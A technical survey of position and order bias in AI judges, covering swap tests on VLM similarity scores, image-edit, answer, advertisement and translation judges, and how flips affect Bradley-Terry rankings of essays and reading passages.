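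A user also can't infer symmetry from a model's general ability. Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between symmetry and performance on eight other benchmarks ranged from 10% for OCRBench, which tests text recognition, to 43% for HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and hallucinations. For MMScore, the range was 50% to 89%. With 23 models, a correlation has to reach about 41% to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and symmetry reaches that only with HallusionBench. Feizi and colleagues therefore overstate the result for symmetry when they describe all their metrics as highly correlated with the benchmarks.

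### A swap test on the models of 2026

Newer models have since replaced all those in PairBench's table. In a more recent paper, *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) had six VLMs rate the similarity of dog photographs from 1 to 9, then swapped the images in 1,000 pairs and collected the scores again.

For five of the six models, PairBench averages the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling a single answer. This removes sampling randomness, so re-query noise should account for little of the change in these models' scores when the images are swapped. Claude Sonnet 5 does not provide probabilities, so its results may include more noise.

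| Judge | Rank correlation between orders | Pearson correlation between orders | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.948 | 0.975 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.837 | 0.921 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.829 | 0.858 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.820 | 0.912 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.57 |

None of the six was symmetric, though most of the average changes were well below one point. The average change ignores the sign, so increases and decreases both add to it. The correlations don't detect uniform shifts, so both would be 1 even if every score fell by two points after a swap.

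These figures can't be converted directly into ε-RelaxSym, but they do put a lower bound on it. Kimi-K3's average change is 0.20, so at most 20% of its pairs can have changed by more than one point, and at least 80% would pass at ε = 1. The same reasoning guarantees only 13% for Qwen3.8-27B, though its true figure could be much higher. It is therefore unclear whether these models are more symmetric than those in PairBench. The images also differ in difficulty, since telling dog breeds apart is harder than telling a sandwich from a spider web.

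The order effects look larger next to the disagreement between models. Qwen3.8-27B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with its own scores after a swap, and also 0.829 with Kimi-K3's scores. The second figure comes from a larger set of 4,950 pairs, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the figures suggest that swapping the images reordered Qwen3.8-27B's scores about as much as switching to Kimi-K3, a different company's model, would have.

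Studies that repeat the same prompt show roughly how much results change from noise alone. In *OpenVAM* (2026), a VLM judge scored the same predictions against the same references three times, and the rank correlations between runs were 0.93 to 0.95. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had VLMs rank the two images in each pair three times. A Claude model gave inconsistent rankings for 0.95% to 1.90% of pairs, depending on which quality it was judging, and most models stayed below 10%. Claude Sonnet 5's correlation of 0.82 after a swap is lower than *OpenVAM*'s figures for repetition, which suggests a real order effect, but the tasks are too different to say how large it is.

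### Image encoders as an alternative

Feizi and colleagues also tested image encoders on the COCO and ImageNet pairs. They used DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, rescaled it to the range from 1 to 10 and rounded it to a whole number. Swapping the images doesn't change this score, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the embeddings.

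An image encoder can't follow the instruction to ignore a transformation, so to make one invariant to rotation, Feizi and colleagues rotated each image by five random amounts and averaged the resulting embeddings. The average depends less on the image's original angle. The scores stay symmetric as long as each image keeps the same averaged embedding when the images are swapped. If a script drew new rotations for each comparison, the scores for the two orders could differ slightly.

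The encoders usually had higher MMScores than the open VLMs, and were comparable to the closed ones except when the transformation changed the colors. They are also much smaller and cheaper to run. For someone who only needs to know how alike two photographs are, these results are a good reason to use an encoder, at least over the VLMs of that period. The comparison leaves out the WhatsUp pairs, because no simple edit to a photograph can stop the objects' positions from affecting an encoder's score.

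Encoders have since become easier to steer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes embeddings that can depend on a short prompt naming the aspect to compare, while the model still processes each image separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues instead train a new version of CLIP for each criterion, such as breed or background. They ask a VLM to score how similar images are by that criterion, then adjust CLIP until the similarities between its embeddings match the scores, with a penalty that preserves its ability to relate images to text.

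The VLM scores each training pair in only one order, and the method uses that score for both orders. This makes the table of scores symmetric without removing the order effect. If the VLM would give 8 in one order and 6 in the other, CLIP learns from whichever score the method collected, not from their average of 7.

Even a symmetric table of scores may be impossible for embeddings to reproduce. Suppose a judge gives Jamaica and Cuba a similarity of 0.9, Cuba and Russia 0.9, and Jamaica and Russia 0. No three embeddings have these cosines, because two cosines of 0.9 force the third to be at least 0.62. In matrix terms, the table

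| | Jamaica | Cuba | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cuba | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

has a negative eigenvalue (about −0.27), which a table of cosines can't have. Ghiasvand and colleagues set negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale the table so that every item again has a similarity of 1 with itself. Here this changes the two scores of 0.9 to 0.73 and the score of 0 to 0.06, which three embeddings can produce. In the four cases that the paper highlights, the correction made image searches slightly more accurate.

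The next table shows the rank correlation between CLIP's similarities and the VLM's scores for dog photographs that were not in the training data, before and after training on each criterion.

| Criterion | Original CLIP | CLIP trained on the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Breed | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Color and lighting | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Pose and viewpoint | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Coat texture | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Background | 0.27 | 0.92 |

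Agreement with a VLM is useful only if the VLM is right, so Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested the method on bird photographs that people had labeled by wing color, bill shape and breast pattern. For each criterion, the version of CLIP trained on it was better at finding birds with similar features than the versions trained on the other two. It also scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than the next best method they tested on a 100-point measure of ranking quality.

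Each new criterion requires another round of scoring and training. For 1,000 dog photographs, the full method used 44,450 VLM judgments, which the paper estimates would cost $28 to $63 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Training the standard version of CLIP took about 78 minutes on one graphics card. A variant that used 14,320 judgments was almost as good at finding dogs of the same breed. After training, comparing two images requires no VLM calls.

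## Image-edit and text judges: verdicts that change with display order

PairBench tests whether a similarity score stays the same when two images swap order. Judges also pick the better of two items, often to rank competing models, and reversing the order of the items can change the winner.

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who created the MT-Bench test questions, found that swapping the order of two text answers could change a language model judge's verdict. Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported the same problem that year in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. Shi and colleagues later distinguished how often verdicts stay the same after a swap from which position the judge favors. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from this period found that 25% to 50% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

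### How often verdicts change, and in which direction

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of items, once with item a first and once with item b first, and gives these verdicts:

| With a first | With b first | Item favored | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | "second" | a both times | 35 |
| "second" | "first" | b both times | 20 |
| "tie" | "tie" | neither | 5 |
| "first" | "first" | a, then b | 26 |
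| "second" | "second" | b, then a | 4 |
| "first" | "tie" | a, then neither | 10 |

Three numbers summarize the table:

- Swap consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge favors the same item, or calls a tie, in both orders. The first three rows meet this condition, so it is 60%.
- The slot-preference rate is the share of non-tied verdicts that go to the first slot. Of the 200 verdicts, 20 are ties and 117 of the remaining 180 are "first", so it is 65%.
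- The share of flips that favor the first slot covers only pairs whose winner changed. There are 30 of these, and the judge answered "first" both times in 26, so it is 87%.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the 30 flips were split evenly between the slots, the slot-preference rate would fall to 53%, but swap consistency would still be 60%. The judge would hardly favor either slot overall, but its verdicts would be just as likely to change when the order is swapped.

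Suppose there are no ties. Let f be the share of pairs for which the judge answers "first" in both orders, and g the share for which it answers "second" in both. Every other pair adds one verdict to each slot, so the slot-preference rate is 1/2 + (f − g)/2. The flip rate is f + g. Readers can therefore work out the direction of the flips from these two rates. The flip rate is also at least twice the distance between the slot-preference rate and 50%.

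### EditJudgeBias: swapping compared with repeating

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced EditJudgeBias, a benchmark for VLMs that judge image edits. It contains 1,196 edits from five public collections, each consisting of a source image, an instruction and the edited result. Earlier work on image editing had largely overlooked display order. The GEditBench v2 benchmark randomized it but did not measure its effect.

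Huang and colleagues' main judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, a set of scoring instructions that they ran on GPT-4o. They tested Qwen3-VL-32B separately to see whether the results would hold for another model. They formed 616 pairs of edits, with both edits in a pair made in response to the same request, and asked the judge to choose A, B or a tie. They then repeated the comparison with the edits swapped and, separately, with the original prompt unchanged. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it.

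Display order is one of 13 cues in the benchmark that should not affect a verdict. Others include stickers, watermarks and a false note saying that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the images. A sticker might hide part of an edit, so Huang and colleagues had to check that such changes did not make the edit worse. Swapping the display order needs no such check, because it leaves both the pixels and the wording of the prompt unchanged.

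Swapping the display order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while repeating the prompt reversed 10.5%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 45.5% and 1.2%. Swapping also reversed more verdicts than repeating did for every other judge.

Qwen3.5-Plus reversed more than half of its verdicts when the two edits swapped positions, whereas a judge choosing at random would reverse half. It usually chose the same position both times, so its verdicts depended more on an edit's position than on the edit itself.

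The repeated prompts also make it possible to estimate the size of the order effect. Let p be the probability that the judge picks edit a when a comes first, and q the probability that it picks a when b comes first. If there are no ties, swapping reverses the verdict with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

and repeating a prompt reverses it with an average probability, over the two orders, of

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

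The difference is (p − q)², which is zero only if order has no effect. For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, swapping the order reverses 66% of verdicts and repeating the same order reverses 30%, a difference of 0.36, or 0.6².

For Qwen3.5-Plus, the difference between the two reversal rates is 0.504, whose square root is 0.71. If the judge was about equally noisy in both orders, swapping the order typically changed its probability of picking a given edit by about 71 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 67 points for Qwen3-VL-32B.

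Qwen3.5-Plus also agreed poorly with people. With the edits in their original order, its choice matched theirs in only 49.9% of the pairs for which it picked a winner, compared with 72.6% to 88.5% for the other four main judges. Even when it picked the same edit in both orders, it agreed with people only 36.7% of the time. Order dependence alone can't explain why these consistent verdicts were worse than chance. The 60.9% therefore comes from an unusually poor judge and is weak evidence of how other models would do.

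### Judges that rank differently on different tests

Huang and colleagues compared the five main judges on three measures: swap consistency, how much irrelevant cues changed a judge's ratings of single edits, and how much the cues changed the correlation between those ratings and human ones. Lower is better for the last two. The table gives each judge's rank in parentheses.

| Judge | Swap consistency | Average change in rating, on a 10-point scale | Average change in correlation with people |
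|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9% (1) | 1.29 (5) | 0.040 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6% (2) | 0.97 (4) | 0.047 (4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6% (3) | 0.53 (1) | 0.027 (1) |
| VIEScore | 68.8% (4) | 0.73 (3) | 0.062 (5) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35.2% (5) | 0.71 (2) | 0.035 (2) |

Qwen3.5-Plus fails the consistency test on 64.8% of pairs and reverses 60.9% of its verdicts. The first figure is probably higher because a change from a winner to a tie counts as inconsistent but not as a reversal.

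Qwen3.5-Plus came second on both rating measures but last on swap consistency, so an evaluator who tested only its ratings would not have learned that its verdicts were the least consistent. In eight of the ten possible pairs of judges, the judge with steadier ratings had less consistent verdicts. With only five judges this could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect that one test can replace the other.

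Gemini 3.5 Flash's last place for ratings is also misleading. When it rated the same edit again without any cue, its ratings changed by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points, at least as much as they changed on average with the cues. Most of its apparent sensitivity to the cues could therefore be noise. Its verdicts on pairs were the most consistent of the five, so a model can be fairly consistent when judging pairs even if its ratings vary.

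Irrelevant information other than order also influenced verdicts. A false note claiming that 90% of evaluators preferred the edit that people had rejected lowered the judges' agreement with people by 19.2 to 28.6 percentage points. Increasing the color saturation or adding a watermark had little effect.

These figures may be hard to reproduce exactly because Huang and colleagues used the models through a relay service that did not disclose the version of each model.

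### Text judges: answers, advertisements and translations

Swap tests on text have also found many inconsistent verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a benchmark called SAGE, in which judges compare two answers to a question. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 3 8B did worse than a judge choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie", which would be inconsistent two thirds of the time.

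SAGE's measure of inconsistency combines order effects with random variation, but a separate test helps to distinguish them. The researchers ran the whole benchmark ten times with Qwen3 4B, covering 9,750 pairs of answers in each run (15 pairs for each of 650 questions). The inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points across runs. If every pair had the same 44% chance of being inconsistent in each run, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5 points. The smaller figure suggests that mostly the same pairs were inconsistent every time, as an order effect would produce.

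People are not perfectly consistent either. When the researchers applied the same measure to human evaluators, the rate reached 33.2% on complex tasks.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. These four versions gave six pairs per conversation, which they tested with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall.

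On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the versions were swapped. The rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.1, the most consistent judge, to 44.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was lower when the advertisement was labeled (28.9%) than when it was not (33.9%). The study's reliability checks did not include repeated prompts, so some of these changes may be noise.

Models that judge translations have the same problem. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models compare two Chinese translations of an English sentence for faithfulness, fluency and style. Average swap consistency was 65.6% for faithfulness, 67.4% for fluency and 65.6% for style. DeepSeek-R1 did best on fluency, with 81.0%, and GPT-4o did worst on style, with 51.5%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 pairs, which would give each judge's figure a margin of error of about six or seven points.

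Gao and colleagues' consistency formula checks whether the outputs in the two orders are equal, which would be the wrong test if "A" and "B" referred to display positions. Their written description makes clear that consistency means giving the same verdict about the translations in both orders.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. Gao and colleagues also combined DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on the three criteria into an overall verdict, which agreed with people 65.3% of the time in the original order and 65.9% after a swap. The swap changed 23.5% of the overall verdicts, but only slightly more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

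The agreement with people of MT-Ranker-XXL, a model trained specifically to rank translations, fell from 61.6% to 41.9% after the swap. For the pairs whose verdict changed, the model must have been right in exactly one of the two orders, and these figures imply that it was the original order about three quarters of the time. More often than not, the better translation was evidently in the slot the model favored. Testing only the original order would have made the model look much better than it was.

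### Flips with and without a preferred slot

Two of these studies report both how often verdicts changed and how often the judge chose the first slot, so we can estimate the direction of the flips. The last column of the table uses the formula for verdicts without ties, since ties made up less than 3% of the total in each case. The advertising figures are for overall preference with labeled advertisements.

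| Judge and task | Verdicts that changed | Slot-preference rate | Estimated share of flips favoring the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation style | 48.5% | 70% | about 90% |
| QwQ-32B, translation style | 23.5% | 51% | about 55% |
| GPT-5.4, advertisements | 13.1% | 49% | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, advertisements | 28.1% | 37% | about 5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly preferred opposite slots, and nearly all of their flips favored the preferred slot. QwQ-32B and GPT-5.4 had almost no overall preference but still changed many verdicts when the order changed. Order may have affected their verdicts differently from pair to pair, or some of the changes may have been noise. Subtracting a fixed bonus for one slot could help with the first two judges but would do almost nothing for the other two.

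Most of the judges that Ai and colleagues tested leaned toward the second version overall. Llama 4 Maverick leaned toward the first, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean. The human annotators chose the first version in about 51% of their non-tied verdicts, so they had no noticeable slot preference as a group. Individual annotators might still have changed their verdicts after a swap. Gao and colleagues chose not to test this with their own annotators, who might have remembered their earlier judgments.

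### Why the rates can't be ranked

Comparing the results is not enough to conclude that judges of one kind of item are more reliable than judges of another.

| Study | Items compared | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Repeated prompts as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Image edits | 10.1% to 64.8% across five judges | Yes |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Answers to questions | 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% for three judges | Repeated runs of the whole benchmark |
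| Ai and colleagues | Positions of an advertisement | 24.4% to 44.1% across eight judges | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Translations | Average of 33% to 34% on each criterion | No |

The rows differ in more than the kind of item, because the studies used different judges, some much older than others. Even for the same judge, the rates would not be comparable, because they depend heavily on the question. When GPT-5.4 compared versions with labeled advertisements, swapping their order changed 12.7% of its verdicts about which version read more naturally, but 51.6% of its verdicts about which advertisement it would be more likely to click, even though both answers came from the same prompt about the same pair of texts. This gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eight judges on average.

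Slot preferences also change with the task, and so does which judge is more biased. Norman and colleagues measured them on MT-Bench, where judges compare answers to general questions. GPT-5.4's slot-preference rate was 8.3 percentage points away from an even split, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.8 points away. On overall preferences for labeled advertisements, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.6 points away and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 12.8.

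Ties make comparisons harder still, since a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly consistent. When Ai and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version with an unlabeled advertisement better preserved the helpfulness of the answer, it called a tie in 91.1% of cases, and only 12.3% of its verdicts changed after a swap. But if it called as many ties in the swapped order, at most about a third of its non-tied verdicts can have stayed the same. On overall preference, where it called a tie in 1.8% of cases, 32.8% of its verdicts changed.

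The prompt affects how often verdicts change with display order. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie when uncertain, while other judges, such as MT-Ranker, can't choose a tie.

Researchers can also count ties differently after collecting the verdicts, which changes the swap consistency they report for the same judge. The invented judge with 100 pairs has a swap consistency of 60% if any change counts as a failure, and 70% if only a change of winner counts. If the evaluator discards every pair with a tie in either order, the swap consistency is 55 out of 85, or 65%.

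Judges were also far less consistent on SAGE's harder set, in which the answers are similar in quality. However, Gao and colleagues found no systematic difference between translations on which their annotators agreed unanimously and those on which they split. To compare two judges fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same pairs, question and tie rule, and repeat some prompts without swapping the order.

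### Repeating a verdict and surviving a swap

Qwen3-VL-32B gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but reversed almost half of them when the two options switched places. Norman and colleagues looked for a similar combination of repeatability and position bias in a larger study of text judges, which covered 21 models from nine companies and about 541,000 judgments. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the first slot's share of wins, so 0 means no preference for either slot and 0.5 means the judge always chose the same one. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would have a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

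Two of the 16 judges with results on both measures did so. Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125. If neither judge called any ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the position bias, so swapping the display order must have changed the winner in at least 38% of pairs for Qwen 3 8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, uses a judge's position bias as its example of a systematic bias that reliability analysis does not detect. High reliability can also result partly from the judge's settings. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, and they cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

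Only 2 of the 16 judges combined high reliability with strong bias. Bias also varied widely within one company's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002, compared with 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues had expected three models designed to reason before answering, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Some judges are inconsistent even when the prompt doesn't change. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between ratings when language models evaluated the same text several times with an identical prompt. Such judges also tend to be inconsistent when the display order is swapped, because the average reversal rate after a swap equals the average rate on repeats plus (p − q)², which can't be negative.

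A position bias near zero does not establish swap consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias of 0.002 means that its wins were split almost evenly between the two slots. That would happen if it never changed a verdict, but also if it changed many and the flips toward each slot cancelled out.

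## School texts and essays: order sensitivity and ranking accuracy

Evaluators often use swap consistency to decide which model to trust as a judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that this can lead evaluators to reject capable judges, because most flips occur on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake has little effect on the final ranking. They tested this on reading passages and student essays, using human ratings to measure how far apart any two texts are.

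### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn verdicts on pairs into a ranking, evaluators usually fit the Bradley-Terry model (1952). It gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Software then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes the model's use in education, where assessors compare pieces of work instead of marking each separately, on the theory that people are better at comparing.

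Suppose i is stronger than j by Δ. A win for i contributes log σ(Δ) to the log-likelihood, and a win for j contributes log σ(−Δ). Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ, flipping the verdict changes the log-likelihood by Δ.

| Strength gap | Probability that the stronger item wins | Log-likelihood if it wins | Log-likelihood if it loses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.644 | −0.744 | 0.1 |
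| 3 | 95.3% | −0.049 | −3.049 | 3 |

At a gap of 0.1, the model predicts that the weaker item will win almost as often as the stronger one, so Brocai and Becker treat a flip there as ordinary noise. At a gap of 3, a win for the weaker item is strong evidence that the judge made an error.

This calculation shows how surprising a flip is, but not how much it changes the ranking. If every item meets every other equally often, ranking by Bradley-Terry strength is the same as ranking by number of wins. A wrong verdict moves one win from the better item to the worse one, whatever the gap between them. Errors on distant pairs distort the ranking more because they add up, while errors on close pairs tend to cancel.

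Suppose two judges each compare seven essays in all 21 possible pairs, and each makes six errors. One judge is wrong about every pair of essays adjacent in the true ranking, and the other is wrong about the six pairs farthest apart in it.

| Essay, from best to worst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without errors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins with errors on neighbors | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
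| Wins with errors on distant pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both judges are right about 15 of the 21 pairs. The judge that confuses neighbors still produces nearly the correct ranking because its errors mostly cancel out. Essay 4, for example, gains a win against essay 3 and loses one to essay 5. The other judge confuses distant essays, and its ranking contains no information. Essay 1 is better than all its distant opponents, so errors on those pairs can only reduce its number of wins.

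### Equal agreement, different rankings

Brocai and Becker found a similar pattern in a simulation. They drew strengths from a normal distribution and generated human verdicts with Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then created artificial judges that each picked the human winner in exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in how much their disagreements were concentrated on distant pairs rather than spread evenly. The more concentrated the disagreements were, the less the judge's ranking resembled the human one.

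The pattern held when the strengths were uniformly distributed and when the simulated people always chose the better item. The differences shrank when the judges agreed with people more often, because there were fewer errors to distribute, so the simulation overstates the effect for judges that agree with people much more than 60% of the time.

### Six judges and 400 texts

For the experiment with real judges, Brocai and Becker used 200 school reading passages from the CLEAR collection and 200 student essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. Teachers had compared the passages in pairs, choosing the one that was easier for students to understand. The essays were 10th-grade work about software that recognizes emotions in faces, and people had graded them from 1 to 6.

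Six small models judged each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each judge's verdicts and computed the rank correlation between the fitted strengths and the human ratings. They also measured swap consistency separately for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in human ratings and the quarter with the largest.

| Texts and judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Flips favoring the first slot | Rank correlation with people |
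|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.691 |
| Readability: GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.825 |
| Readability: Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 89% | 0.755 |
| Readability: Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% | 0.788 |
| Readability: Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.676 |
| Readability: Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 99% | 0.830 |
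| Essays: GPT-5.4-nano | 79% | 74% | 85% | 21% | 0.677 |
| Essays: GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% | 0.674 |
| Essays: Ministral-3-3B | 78% | 65% | 94% | 2% | 0.726 |
| Essays: Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 77% | 94% | 2% | 0.690 |
| Essays: Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% | 0.668 |
| Essays: Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 78% | 95% | 86% | 0.735 |

On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rank correlations (0.676 and 0.691) were not significantly different statistically. When a model's choice flips with the order, each text gets one win, which is equivalent to a tie. Gemma-3-4B's ranking therefore depended on the minority of pairs for which its choice stayed the same. These were more often the distant pairs, since it flipped on 91% of the closest ones.

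Between the two GPT models, greater consistency did not go with greater accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano were about equally consistent on the readability texts, but GPT-5.4-mini ranked them much more accurately. On the essays, GPT-5.4-nano was significantly more consistent, but the two models' rankings were equally accurate.

Brocai and Becker then treated each judge on each set of texts as one data point, giving 12 in total. Consistency on the most distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.897 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.245 for the closest pairs and 0.559 for all pairs, which was not significant after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.198).

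Overall consistency may still be informative despite that result. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.07, and with 12 points the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0 to 0.86. This overlaps the interval for distant pairs, about 0.67 to 0.97. The points also aren't independent, because each judge appears twice. Overall consistency has a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.83 within the essays and 0.37 within the readability texts. Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge by far, also had the least accurate ranking on both sets.

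The two measures still differ when Gemma-3-4B is excluded. The correlation with accuracy falls to about 0.24 for overall consistency, but only to about 0.85 for consistency on distant pairs. Brocai and Becker also repeated the essay analysis without pairs with the same human grade, which were 28% of the total. The correlation for distant pairs did not change.

Consistency on distant pairs is hard to measure without human ratings, which are needed to identify those pairs. An evaluator who has such ratings can compare the judge's ranking with them directly and doesn't need consistency as a proxy. Overall consistency is popular largely because it requires no human ratings, and Brocai and Becker do not offer a replacement that also works without them.

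### Bias or indecision

Brocai and Becker interpret flips on close pairs as indecision, meaning that the texts are too similar for the judge to separate. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, similarly treats a reversed verdict as a comparison that the judge can't resolve. It reports these cases separately because averaging the two orders would hide them.

Several studies support the link between flips and difficulty. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges and found that consistency rose with the quality gap, though with many exceptions. Part of this relationship comes from their method. They estimated the gap from the judge's own verdicts and counted flips as ties, so two systems whose comparisons often flipped would appear close in quality even if they weren't. Brocai and Becker avoid this problem by measuring the gap with human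 ratings.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They varied the difficulty by including or leaving out a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, moving the correct answer from first to second place lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points for four of the models. For the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 84.6%. Without the passage, the same change lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.2% to 28.8%, partly because more of its responses were unusable, and lowered Gemini 1.5's from 76.5% to 61.2%.

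But if a judge were only guessing on close pairs, about half of its flips would favor each slot. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, the share favoring the first slot was 86% or more in seven of the 12 cases, and 3% or less in three others. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favored the first text when it judged readability and the second when it judged essays. Labruna and colleagues also found that the preferred slot changed with the task. When the models had to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit comments, all five did better with the correct choice second. Gemma-3-12B was right 82.3% of the time in that order and 30.2% in the other, so at least 52% of its verdicts must have flipped.

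As in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated prompts suggest that the flips are systematic. Most of the judges Shi and colleagues tested gave highly repeatable verdicts even at a temperature of 1.

Bias and indecision can therefore occur together. A judge may have a coherent but weak sense of which text is better, plus a bias toward one position that outweighs it when the texts are close in quality. Brocai and Becker's data fit this account. No judge ever preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. Most violations of transitivity were cases in which swapping the order changed the judge's choice between a and b and between b and c, but not between a and c. This would be expected if a and c were far enough apart in quality to overcome the position bias and the other pairs were not.

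*Will the Judge Flip?* measured how well the margin between the probabilities of a judge's two possible verdicts predicted a flip on 534 pairs. If flips came from ordinary indecision, a narrow margin should predict them. The margin's AUROC was 0.743 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.518 for Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a pair that flips above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A judge with a strong slot preference can produce a wide margin in both orders even though its answer changes.

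A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations just before the verdict did better, with 0.850 for Qwen3-8B and 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations therefore contain information about whether a verdict depends on order, even when the verdict looks confident. Providers of closed models don't offer access to these activations, so the classifier can't be used with those models.

The same study compared the verdicts with reference answers. Even when swapping the order didn't change the verdict, it was right for only 60% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge. When the verdict flipped, the one from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time. This range is less informative than it seems, because accuracy on flipped pairs always averages 50% over the two orders, however good the judge is.

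### When close pairs and single orders matter

Brocai and Becker assume that the judge sees each pair in both orders, so that a slot preference produces ties. Their argument therefore does not justify running a single fixed order. On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B chose whichever text came first in both orders for 78% of pairs. If a script always put the text with the lower file number first, those 78% of verdicts would depend only on file number, and the ranking would largely reproduce the order of the files.

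Random order is less harmful because the position bonus then goes to different texts in different comparisons. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models compare 5,000 random pairs of student essays. They calculated scores from the verdicts with and without a second run in the reverse order, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Between 10.4% and 51.4% of verdicts changed after a swap, depending on the model and dataset.

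Adding the second order changed agreement with human scores by between −0.006 and +0.026, where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B, on the dataset where 51.4% of its verdicts changed with the order. These results support the claim that a judge whose verdicts often change with the order can still score essays well. But the method also trains a small network to predict scores from the essays' embeddings, which may smooth out individual errors.

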